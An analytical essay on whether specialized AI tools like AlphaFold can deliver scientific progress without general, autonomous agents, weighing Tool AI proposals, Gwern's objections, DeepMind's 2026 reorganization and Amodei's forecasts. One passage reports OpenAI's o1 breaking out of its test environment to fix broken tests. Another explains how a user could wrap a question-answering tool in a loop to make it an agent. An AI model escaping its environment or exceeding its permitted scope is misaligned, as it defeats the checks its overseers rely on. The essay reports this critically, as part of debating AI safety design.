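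Aguirre would keep people involved in the important decisions and limit how much capability, generality and autonomy a single system can combine. Bengio's approach is more permissive in that it relies mainly on how the system is trained, and he hopes that Scientist AI will eventually help people build superintelligence safely. Scientist AI isn't available yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. At first, these products will block risky actions by other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini. That would make agents safer to use but would not replace them in research.

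### How much of this AlphaFold supports

AlphaFold is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, so it is good evidence for von Wendt's proposal and much weaker evidence for the other two. The plasma controller adds a little more evidence, because it works too fast for a person to approve each change and so shows that a narrow system can be useful while acting by itself. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents like this one may be safe enough if they can act only within their own domain.

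Neither case involves a general system that is highly capable but has little autonomy, and Aguirre's "almost everything" depends heavily on such systems. His Tool AI includes "smart and general passive 'oracles'", which answer questions on any subject but don't act, as well as human-level general systems and composite systems. If a language model used as an oracle found a cure for Alzheimer's disease, Aguirre could fairly count the cure as a success for Tool AI, but it would also be a success for general-purpose models and evidence against the idea that specialized systems are enough.

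The critics therefore claim that we can do without both generality and autonomy. AlphaFold supports the first claim for one important problem. It supports the second only weakly, because predicting a structure from a sequence gives a system very little opportunity to act autonomously. A better test of the second claim would compare general-purpose models that answer scientists' questions with the same models working as agents on the same research problems.

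Some tasks are also less narrow than they look. Aguirre's own example is driving. A fairly small system can drive reasonably well, but driving safely takes a lot of general knowledge, such as what a child chasing a ball will probably do next. If many scientific problems are like this, there will be fewer successes like AlphaFold than von Wendt hopes.

AlphaFold's safety doesn't carry over to general tools either. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that. Aguirre partly agrees, admitting in a footnote that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that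 people can't easily make autonomous.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies future technologies, has published a scenario called the Tool AI Pathway. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviews with Aguirre and others, and it explores the idea that tools could provide "many" of the benefits people expect from AGI. "Many" is easier to defend than "almost everything", but a scenario can only show how such a future might work.

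### Why tools might not stay tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, is the best-known objection to Tool AI. Branwen argues that agents will beat tools commercially and intellectually.

The commercial argument is that human decisions slow a process down. If they take up half the time, even infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. As the AI improves, the person causes a larger share of the delay and eventually introduces mistakes. In chess, strong players working with computers once beat computers alone, but from about 2007 human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Customers also prefer results to advice. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and would be happier still if they didn't have to drive.

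This is convincing about trading and chess, but much less so about laboratory science. Suppose a scientist takes a day to choose an experiment that then runs for 90 days. Making that choice instantly would save about 1 percent of the time. In mathematics or programming, where a computer may check an answer in seconds, the person could easily cause most of the delay. The loss from insisting on tools therefore varies a great deal between fields, and it may be fairly small in much of medicine, unless agents also choose much better experiments.

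Gwern's other argument is that agency makes a system better at learning. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some dose, and a laboratory wants to locate that dose to within a thousandth of the possible range. With randomly chosen doses, this would take about a thousand tests. A system that chooses each dose based on earlier results can halve the remaining range every time and finish in about ten. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which reached professional level by learning to predict human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself. Finally, Gwern argues that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

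The best reply is that choosing an action and carrying it out are separate jobs. The system in the drug example has to pick the next dose, but a technician can administer it and report the result, and the system would still need only about ten tests. Scientist AI is supposed to work this way. Much of what Gwern counts as agency is milder still, such as deciding which parts of an input deserve the most computation. AlphaFold's attention mechanism already does that, and nobody considers AlphaFold a dangerous agent. AlphaGo did need to act to learn, but only on a simulated board, and Aguirre lists it among the narrow, controllable systems he would allow.

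The argument that an agent can always act as a tool is valid, but it doesn't show how much better the agent would be. If the advantage is small, giving it up for safety could be reasonable. The advantage is probably largest on long tasks that need broad judgment at every step and give quick feedback, because a person using a tool would have to approve thousands of small decisions.

The commercial pressure to adopt agents is harder to answer. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of disasters could slow or even stop their adoption, "but the pressure will always be there". Eric Drexler, whom Gwern lists as an opponent, argues that narrow tools will win economically anyway. Aguirre doesn't rely on that prediction and wants governments to enforce the limits.

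Enforcement would be fairly easy if all the tools were like AlphaFold, which nobody could turn into a general agent by giving it more freedom. But Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could turn even Scientist AI, a capable general tool, into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back the result. A short program could automate these steps. They propose using a second copy of the system to screen out dangerous answers, but say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties.

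## The case for solving intelligence first

DeepMind, the company that made AlphaFold, wants to build the general AI that the critics hope to do without. Hassabis and his co-founders started it in 2010 to build AGI, and sold it to Google in 2014. In *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, the University of Cambridge's account of a talk he gave there in 2025, Hassabis recalls that they used to describe their mission as two steps, first to "solve Artificial Intelligence" and then to "use it to solve everything else".

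The argument for taking the steps in that order is:

1. The hardest problems in many sciences are short of the same thing, the intelligence to find a good answer among a vast number of possible ones.
2. A general method could supply that intelligence to all of them.
3. Building a separate specialized system for each problem is slow.
4. So anyone who wants to solve many problems should work on general intelligence first.

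Kohli defends the first premise by arguing that many of the hardest scientific problems are problems of search and reasoning. Hassabis treats choosing a move in Go and choosing a drug molecule as the same kind of task. In both, a program learns which options are plausible and then searches those for the one that scores best. Suppose a Go player has 200 legal moves at every turn. A program that looks six moves ahead would have to consider 64 trillion sequences. If it has learned to pick the ten most plausible moves at each turn, it has to consider only a million.

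Some scientists doubt that intelligence is the missing input. Even if it is, working on general intelligence first might not be the quickest way to supply it. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Hassabis says that AlphaFold took five or six years' work and was the hardest thing DeepMind had done. Suppose, for illustration, that each specialized system takes 100 person-years to build, while a general system takes 10,000, plus 10 for each problem people apply it to. For 50 problems, the specialized systems would take 5,000 person-years and the general one 10,500. For 200 problems, the figures would be 20,000 and 12,000. The general system would take less work beyond about 111 problems.

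This result could change if different teams build specialized systems at the same time, since a hundred systems needn't take longer than one if there are enough people and money. A general system also saves less when data is the main cost. Measuring protein structures cost billions of dollars, and the measurements would have cost just as much if a general system had needed them.

General systems may also have the advantage of connecting fields. Kohli points out that hardly anyone is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, while one AI system could draw on both. Hassabis and Manyika discuss the same idea in their 2026 conversation, and Hassabis expects connections between distant fields to produce the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years. A system trained only on proteins can't identify a technique from physics that would help with genetics. However, AlphaFold isn't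 evidence that a general system would identify one, because it was people who worked out how to apply ideas from language research to proteins.

### Root-node problems

Hassabis pictures knowledge as a tree, and he calls a problem a root-node problem if it holds back entire branches. Protein structure was one such problem, because structures help researchers understand diseases and design drugs. Fusion is another, because cheap, clean energy would make it practical to remove salt from seawater almost anywhere, or to split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel.

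Kohli looks for problems that scientists broadly agree traditional methods won't solve within ten years. DeepMind then forms a team from several disciplines, builds what he calls "bespoke tools", and works on the problem until it is solved.

This is a good strategy, but it fits poorly with the argument for solving intelligence first, which is strongest if there are hundreds of problems to solve. If a few problems hold back large parts of science, a few specialized systems could remove most of the obstacles. In the example above, solving 20 root-node problems would take 2,000 person-years with specialized systems and 10,200 with the general system.

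The best reply is that someone still has to pursue the new lines of research. A biologist who has a protein's structure must decide what the structure suggests about a disease, which experiment to do next, and how to interpret the result. There are far too many such questions for anyone to build a specialized system for each.

Hassabis and his colleagues often call AlphaFold a "proof point", but not always of the same thing. In *The future of intelligence*, a Google DeepMind podcast from late 2025, Hassabis says it proved that AI could solve root-node problems. In an article for AlphaFold 2's fifth anniversary, DeepMind calls it proof that AI can be a powerful tool for science. The Nobel lecture forecasts that AlphaFold could usher in an era of "digital biology". Someone could accept all of these claims and still think that specialized systems are enough, because none of them requires general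 AI.

### Step two came first

The obvious objection to the two-step plan is that DeepMind didn't follow it. AlphaFold solved its problem in 2020, when nobody had solved intelligence. In the conversation with Manyika published in early 2026, Hassabis still said that AI systems were not close to AGI.

Hassabis answers that he never meant people to wait. In the podcast he said his original plan, 15 or 20 years ago, was to work carefully toward AGI in the laboratory and branch off useful technology along the way. He imagined "a whole bunch" of systems like AlphaFold, and thought they might cure cancer while the work on AGI continued. The interviewer, Hannah Fry, reminded him that he had recently said he would have preferred this slower route. He replied that the world had both lost and gained something by not taking it.

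This refutes the complaint about the order but concedes a lot to the critics. The head of a leading AGI company thought specialized systems might cure cancer before AGI existed. Von Wendt could accept almost all of that plan and leave out only the last step.

Hassabis can answer this objection only if narrow scientific successes depend on the pursuit of general AI. If AlphaFold was possible only because DeepMind was trying to build general AI, then abandoning general AI might also prevent future successes like AlphaFold.

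### What AlphaFold owed to general research

The timing supports Hassabis. By his account, the project began roughly the day after his team came home from Seoul, where AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) write that AlphaGo persuaded DeepMind that its methods were ready for important scientific problems.

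AlphaFold 2 and AlphaGo worked quite differently. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself and chose moves by searching through possible continuations. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that researchers had measured, and it predicted a protein's shape from sequences without comparing a long list of candidates. Hassabis describes both as learned models that guide a search, which fits AlphaGo well but AlphaFold 2 only loosely.

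AlphaFold's developers borrowed most clearly from language research, which supplied attention and the training task of filling in hidden parts of a sequence. They also adapted the method of training a network on its own confident predictions, which other researchers had used for image recognition.

These methods are general in the sense that they work in many fields, but a system built with them can still be specialized. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network that popularized attention, and tested it mainly on translation. One of the most useful general methods in AI therefore came from work on a fairly narrow problem. AlphaFold needed methods like this, but it was built without the general-purpose models of 2020.

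Much of the rest came from people who knew about proteins. Hassabis says DeepMind had to bring in biologists, chemists and biophysicists for AlphaFold 2. The finished system has 32 component algorithms, all necessary, and its designers built in knowledge of evolution and of the angles between chemical bonds. John Jumper, who led the team, had a doctorate in theoretical chemistry. In his farewell message, quoted in The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, he thanks Hassabis for taking "a real chance" on him just six months after he finished his doctorate.

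Biology also supplied the data and the test. Hassabis calls the roughly 150,000 known structures "just about enough data", which suggests that DeepMind might have failed if it had tried much earlier. CASP, a blind test that has run since 1994, let the company measure how much it still had to improve. The first AlphaFold won in 2018, but its predictions weren't accurate enough for experimenters to use. A blind test is harder to game than a test on structures DeepMind had kept out of its own training data, so biologists had good reason to trust the result.

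But DeepMind's rivals had the same public data and published methods, so these cannot explain why it won. DeepMind's advantages were a large full-time team with varied skills, plenty of computing power for experiments, and patience. About six months after its 2018 victory, the company concluded that the first AlphaFold would never be good enough and started again. For the next six months to a year, the new system was worse than the old one. Hassabis says DeepMind's experience with games helped it keep going. A university group whose grant was about to run out might have gone back to the old system.

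The ambition to build AGI probably helped here, since it attracted talented people and persuaded Google to pay them. But a well-funded laboratory with no interest in AGI could also hire engineers and biologists and give them five years. Computing power would not have been a serious obstacle, because the final training run took far less computation than training a large language model. The failed versions must have added to the total, though.

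### What outsiders managed

RoseTTAFold, developed by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, shows how much an academic group could do. Baker's group came second at CASP14. DeepMind outlined how AlphaFold 2 worked at the meeting that followed in late 2020, but did not release its code. Minkyung Baek, Baker and their colleagues then experimented with networks based on similar ideas.

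The best of these had three tracks, one each for the sequence, the distances between pairs of amino acids, and the positions of the amino acids in space. The tracks exchanged information repeatedly, so that a better guess about the distances could improve the positions, and vice versa. By the summer of 2021, RoseTTAFold's accuracy approached but did not match AlphaFold 2's. The two teams published their papers on the same day in July.

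DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 2 but not for training it, so Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia and their collaborators wrote their own version, OpenFold. They trained it from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. They also found that it did surprisingly well even when they cut down the training data. This casts only some doubt on Hassabis's remark that there was "just about enough" data, because the group used a design that DeepMind had already refined with all the data.

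The same thing happened with AlphaFold 3. DeepMind described it in May 2024, and by November a group at MIT had released Boltz-1, an open system it reported to be about as accurate. Scientific American reports that independent groups have since developed their own versions and extensions, which is why Moult doubts that losing DeepMind's team will do serious harm.

Academics could therefore come close to AlphaFold 2 within about seven months of hearing how it worked. By then they evidently had enough data, skill and computers. Before that, they had lacked the right design and the knowledge that a solution was possible, and DeepMind gave them both. Nobody knows how long they would have taken on their own. Hassabis says there had been little progress in the decade before the first AlphaFold, so it could have been many years. But neural networks were improving quickly, and a hundred groups were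 looking for ways to use them.

The evidence from outside DeepMind therefore supports a weaker version of Hassabis's reply. A company trying to build AGI developed this kind of system first and probably saved biologists several years. The evidence doesn't show that only such a company could have done it, and once the idea was public, continuing this kind of work no longer required an AGI company.

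### The break-up of 2026

In 2026 DeepMind moved away from the approach that had produced AlphaFold. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that earlier in the year Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler had joined Code Strike, a Google team formed to make the company's AI better at writing code. In June Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, decided to follow him.

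By July 29, when the Financial Times reported the end of the AlphaFold team, most of the original authors had changed jobs within the company, and nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors had left. Kohli told the newspaper that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on grand challenges, each with a concrete goal. "The strategy has evolved," he said. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, he said DeepMind was now also building systems based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to help scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

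Some of the AlphaFold researchers went to projects on enzyme design, fusion and genomics, and others went to Isomorphic Labs. Although The Decoder writes that DeepMind is abandoning its old approach, these researchers are still working on specialized scientific problems, whatever kind of AI they now use.

A week later, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, explain the change to employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis writes that AGI now feels "close at hand" and that he wants time to influence what happens next. He also planned to spend more time on Isomorphic, which he continued to lead. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory day to day. In Axios' *Google DeepMind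 CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he describes his "primary focus" as delivering the company's plans for Gemini.

It is unclear whether DeepMind tried both approaches and found that general systems were better for science. Kohli does write in his essay that the new agents are more general than specialist models and better suited to open-ended exploration. Jumper's departure might also support this conclusion. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, Kahn (2026) writes that Jumper was intrigued by the idea of using language models as scientific tools. Kahn, who has interviewed him many times, doubts that he would have left unless he saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. But Jumper had given no public reason, and the opportunity might have been better because Anthropic gave biology a higher priority, whatever the merits of its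 models.

Moult and Marks both suggest a simpler explanation, that the team had finished its job. This fits the timing, because a DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. It also explains why some researchers went on to enzymes and genomics, but not why two of the most important ones went to work on coding. DeepMind also still had protein problems to solve, since Kohli writes that his team is still trying to predict how proteins move and what they do.

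Commercial pressure explains the coding work much better. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company for neglecting coding while its rivals pulled ahead, and Google admitted it needed to improve. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) adds that Google was on track to spend $190 billion that year, and that its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, had turned negative. AlphaFold brought prestige but little direct revenue, and Hassabis's decision to give it away had reportedly caused friction inside Google.

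Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the company on the day Hassabis changed jobs. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean said that outside a public company his team could make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest. This suggests that such choices had been harder at Google, although Google is also an investor in Discovery Loop.

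Google disputes some of this. A spokesperson said that Hassabis's new role was an expanded one that would let him concentrate on science and long-term strategy, and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Kahn notes that DeepMind still had a large team working on fundamental science, though he reports a sense that science mattered less there than it had just before ChatGPT.

Each of the three explanations is probably true of some of the people who moved. The completion of the task explains many of the early moves, and commercial pressure explains the rush to improve Gemini. There is much less evidence that DeepMind had found general systems to be better at science. A company that had fallen behind its rivals would have moved talented people to its main product even if specialized systems were still the best scientific tools. The change of strategy is therefore about as likely on the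 critics' view as on the developers', so it is weak evidence for either.

Isomorphic Labs is a useful comparison because it works on problems close to AlphaFold's and has drug companies as partners, including Novartis and Eli Lilly. It announced a new specialized system in February 2026, and Hassabis chose to give the company more of his time. Alphabet would have had little reason to keep developing specialized protein models there if it had decided they were obsolete. It seems to have stayed interested in specialized science where it expected to make money.

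There could still be a financial case for solving intelligence first, regardless of which systems are better at science. Companies can sell a general model to hundreds of millions of people and spend some of the revenue on research that would never pay for itself. Hassabis says in the podcast that commercial success has brought far more resources into AI and sped up progress, but that the resulting race makes it hard to do rigorous science. The AlphaFold team experienced both effects, since Google could afford to support them for years and then needed some of them to work on Gemini.

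## The case that general agents could compress a century of science

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company Jumper left DeepMind to join. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that general AI will let biology and medicine make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He expects this progress to include eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan to 150.

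The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives. He prefers this term to "AGI" and uses it to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person could do remotely through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Aguirre wants to forbid exactly this combination of capability, generality and autonomy.

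### The virtual biologist

Many biologists doubt that AI can do so much for their field, because they think it can analyze data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they are imagining the wrong kind of AI. His "virtual biologist" would do everything biologists do, including inventing measurement techniques and designing experiments. It would run those experiments by controlling robots or telling people what to do.

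This makes AlphaFold an awkward example for him. He calls its success a "proof of principle", though he admits that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. But AlphaFold analyzes data that other people collected, which is the view of AI he wants biologists to give up, so its success is hardly evidence that AI can do the rest of a biologist's job.

The main argument rests on Amodei's estimate that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a much larger number of talented, creative researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and that most other progress follows from them.

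His evidence is historical. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The successful projects were often small and unfashionable, so a lack of money can't have been the main obstacle. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Most don't depend on one another, so copies of an AI could work on many at once.

CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. He writes that biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Researchers noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but they only connected them with immunity in the mid-2000s, when they could compare the sequences with the DNA of many viruses. They then needed years of experiments to find out which molecules did the cutting. A genius in 1990 would have lacked most of this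 information, so better thinking might have saved some of the 25 years, but probably not most.

The rest of the evidence has similar problems. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better equipment and better students, all of which help with the next. People also remember the small, unfashionable projects that worked and forget the ones that failed.

The forecast also requires ordinary research to speed up. Suppose major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as often, while everything else continues at its usual pace. Biology would then move 5.5 times as fast, and 5 to 10 years would bring roughly 28 to 55 years of progress.

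### What would still take time

Amodei is very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some can't begin until others have finished. He lists five things that limit the value of extra intelligence: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories and too little data to choose between them, so extra intelligence might not help them much, except in building a bigger accelerator sooner.

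He expects these limits to matter most at first. Later, AI might get around some of them, perhaps by developing cell experiments that replace slower animal experiments. Some readers think he is too cautious, since nobody knows what could be achieved with many times humanity's total intellectual effort. Critics who expect trials and data to hold medicine back for much longer have a more serious objection.

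Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Weak effects slow trials partly because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. Drugs that work very well need smaller trials and can be approved faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he assumes that an excellent new drug would take about a year.

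Amodei has since put more emphasis on regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory system, and that AI will "jam or overload" that system unless governments reform it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests. Compressing a century of science therefore depends partly on government reform.

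### What Amodei has said since

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described the earlier essay as the "dream" of a civilization that had already dealt with AI's risks. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) forecast cures for most major diseases within "the next 5–10 years". He repeated the forecast that month after Claude found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). According to Sina's Chinese-language report (2026), he said the forecast depends on people applying AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

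Anthropic began selling its shares to the public in November. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's investor video, in which Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade". Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Amodei was more careful after the shares began trading. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* quotes him as saying that "all we have are early results" and that trials will still take time.

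The timetable has hardly changed. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, which would put the results between 2031 and 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also means by 2036. But the caveats are mostly gone. In the 2024 essay, he expected some rare cancers to persist and warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

The new deadline is also tight by his own figures. In June 2026 he still thought powerful AI was probably a year or two away, so his 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2038. To meet the deadline, a drug would have to enter the system by 2028 or 2029 if approval still took seven or eight years. A company selling shares has a reason to sound confident, which may explain why the caveats disappeared. It doesn't explain the forecast itself, which was made two years before the share sale.

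### Which steps need an agent

A virtual biologist would choose questions, invent methods, run projects and direct laboratory work. These jobs require different amounts of generality and autonomy.

Choosing a research question takes a great deal of generality. Someone looking for a new way to edit genes would have had little reason to study bacterial immunity, so a useful adviser has to know about both. The adviser doesn't need autonomy, because it could suggest twenty questions and let a scientist pick one. Specialized tools help less with this choice. AlphaFold, for example, can't identify which proteins a biologist should study.

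Inventing a method also requires generality, and often many failed attempts, which an agent could get through faster. People with specialized tools can still do much of this work, especially when improving an existing method. For example, a protein design system can propose candidates for a better gene-editing protein, which people can then test. People also invented AlphaFold, though Amodei suggests in a footnote that general AI could speed up the design of more tools like it. If it did, both sides could claim the new tools as successes.

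Autonomy matters most in running projects. Suppose a million copies of an AI work ten times as fast as people, and each needs a person's approval every time it finishes what a person could do in a day. People would have to give ten million approvals a day, which would take 100,000 reviewers if each could handle 100 a day. Far fewer reviewers would be needed if the copies spent most of their time waiting for cells to grow, but a million copies would then also be less useful.

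Laboratory work may need autonomy without much generality. For example, a narrow program with a robot could run Gwern's search for a toxic dose. General knowledge becomes more useful when something unexpected happens, such as contamination that makes a failed drug look successful. A human technician can handle many of these problems, and Amodei accepts that people might carry out the AI's experiments.

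Amodei's emphasis on ingenuity supports the case for general AI much better than the case for autonomous AI. If biology now makes one major discovery a year, a tenfold increase means ten. Human scientists could surely examine ten excellent ideas a year, or even a thousand promising ones, and test them with specialized tools. A general system that only answered questions might therefore provide much of the benefit. Agents would have a larger advantage if finding those ten discoveries took millions of small decisions, or if following them up required far more skilled labor than people could supply. Amodei probably believes both conditions hold, but his historical examples don't establish either.

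### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach a similar conclusion about technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from the amount of research effort, whereas Amodei starts from the history of discoveries.

Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. According to Forethought's summary, AI's "cognitive labor", the amount of thinking AI models can do, grows more than twentyfold a year. If AI currently does 1 percent as much research as humans, then after two years of twentyfold growth it would do four times as much as humans, and the total would be about five times what it is now. Human effort alone, growing at 5 percent a year, would take more than 30 years to increase that much.

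MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is likely even under conservative assumptions. Their argument doesn't require AI to improve its own software in a feedback loop. They expect very rapid progress even if growth in computing power stops soon and algorithms improve more slowly. The crucial condition is that AI "meaningfully substitutes for human researchers".

Even severe diminishing returns to research would only delay the acceleration if research effort kept growing twentyfold a year. Returns diminish because the easiest discoveries come first and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Suppose that multiplying the effort by ten only doubles the speed of progress. A tenfold speed-up would then take about 2,100 times the effort, which twentyfold annual growth would reach in less than three years.

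The more serious problem is that ideas can't fully substitute for laboratory work. If a project needs both, a thousand times as many ideas won't produce a thousand times as many results. Even if the amount of thinking grows twentyfold, the number of microscopes, patients or factories may not. AI could help people build some of these faster, but we can't infer how much faster from the growth rate of AI.

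Forethought and Amodei both estimate a speed-up of about ten times, but their agreement is not independent confirmation, because both assume that a shortage of skilled thinking is the main thing slowing research down. If that assumption is wrong, both forecasts are probably much too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that faster progress could bring new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies, with little time to decide what to do about them.

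### Medicine and the rest of the economy

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work throughout the economy, makes a different argument for general agents. It appears in the comments on Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). Guy Raveh had commented that most of AI's scientific advances so far seemed to come from biological tools like AlphaFold, while language models had caused most of the problems. Raveh concluded that developers could in theory speed up the first kind of AI and slow down the second.

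Barnett replied in March 2026 that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can take over many kinds of jobs, because medicine relies on industries that have little to do with medical research. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, since the scanners needed other industries, including large-scale helium liquefaction. He therefore predicts that better medical AI alone won't cure cancer, prevent Alzheimer's or reverse aging.

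Barnett is right that discoveries are only part of medicine, but this is also a problem for Amodei. If progress depends on the whole economy, ten times as many discoveries won't bring ten times as much progress. Digital agents can't liquefy helium either. They could help design liquefaction plants and organize their construction, but people or robots would still have to build them, which might take decades. Barnett's argument suggests that general agents would eventually do more than specialized tools, but gives less reason to expect this within ten years.

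Medicine can also draw on far more industry now than it could in 1925. A company that uses specialized AI to find a new pill can often make it in existing factories and sell it through existing pharmacies. And Barnett compares one specialized tool with agents that do many kinds of work. A fairer comparison would be between those agents and specialized systems for many industries, which might improve the control of chemical plants as well as drug design.

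Barnett adds that the usefulness of general agents is "precisely what makes them risky", so nobody can eliminate the danger without making them less useful. This is partly true, because an agent that can run a company could also run a criminal one. But two equally capable agents can differ in what they try to do, what they have access to, and how closely people watch them. Barnett writes that language models have become more reliable at following safety guidelines over the past several years. They also became much more useful in that time, so danger and usefulness need not rise together.

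### The cost of delay

If general AI would save many lives, many people could die because of a delay in building it. The world has tens of thousands of leading biomedical researchers, and AI might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions, all better than the best humans. On this argument, someone who expects people to cure cancer by 2200 should think such AI would have a good chance of curing it within years of arriving.

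General agents could enormously accelerate science even if testing, manufacturing and distribution added a few years at the end. A common objection is that these steps caused most of the delay for the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists designed very quickly. But suppose a disease would be cured in 2200 without AI. If the AI arrived in 2035 and found a cure almost at once, five years of trials and manufacturing would still bring the cure in 2040.

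The argument is weaker if the delays come during the research. Suppose finding the cure takes twenty rounds of experiments, each lasting three years and depending on the one before. The cure would arrive no earlier than 2095, however many researchers there were. Better researchers might need only five rounds, which would bring the date forward to 2050. The number of lives at stake therefore depends heavily on how many rounds intelligence can eliminate, and nobody knows how many that is for cancer.

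Barnett argues for accelerating AI because delay would let people die whom AI might have saved. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Both judgments are consistent with Bostrom's figures, which imply that delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 points a year. Barnett says that nearly a billion people who might otherwise have lived would die during a ten-year delay. But at the current death rate, the total would be about 620 million, even if AI could have prevented every death.

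He favors acceleration because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems they found. This is a good argument about failures that people can survive and learn from, but it is much less reassuring about extinction.

Amodei wants to slow AI development even though he takes seriously the harm delay can do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete stop, partly because of the benefits AI would bring.

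Estimates of the harm from delaying general AI can't show that medicine needs it, because they assume that it does. Barnett's figure of nearly a billion would be relevant only if specialized tools achieved far less during the delay than general AI would have.

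## The case that intelligence is not the main constraint

Some doctors, economists and computer scientists think most of the delay in science comes from slow experiments, poor data, and the institutions that approve new treatments and pay for them. They doubt that enough of the right kind of AI would make science move much faster, although developers and critics of general AI usually agree that it would.

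### What slows down cancer research

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026), Emilia Javorsky writes that she has seen how people develop new therapies, and that intelligence "was definitely not the bottleneck". Javorsky is a physician who has run clinical trials and co-founded startups, and she now works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded. Her father died of esophageal cancer. The five-year survival rate for the disease was about 20 percent around 2011, when she started medical school, and 21.9 percent fourteen years later.

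Part of her explanation is that cancer keeps turning out to be more complicated than researchers thought. The "Hallmarks of Cancer", a standard list of traits that cancers share, grew from 6 to at least 14 between 2000 and 2022. Even cells in the same tumor can go wrong in different ways, so a treatment may help only some patients. *Cancer has a surprising amount of detail* gives the example of Herceptin, a breast cancer drug that blocks a protein called HER2. In trials in the 1990s, women whose tumors made too much HER2 lived longer with the drug, but it is useless against tumors that don't.

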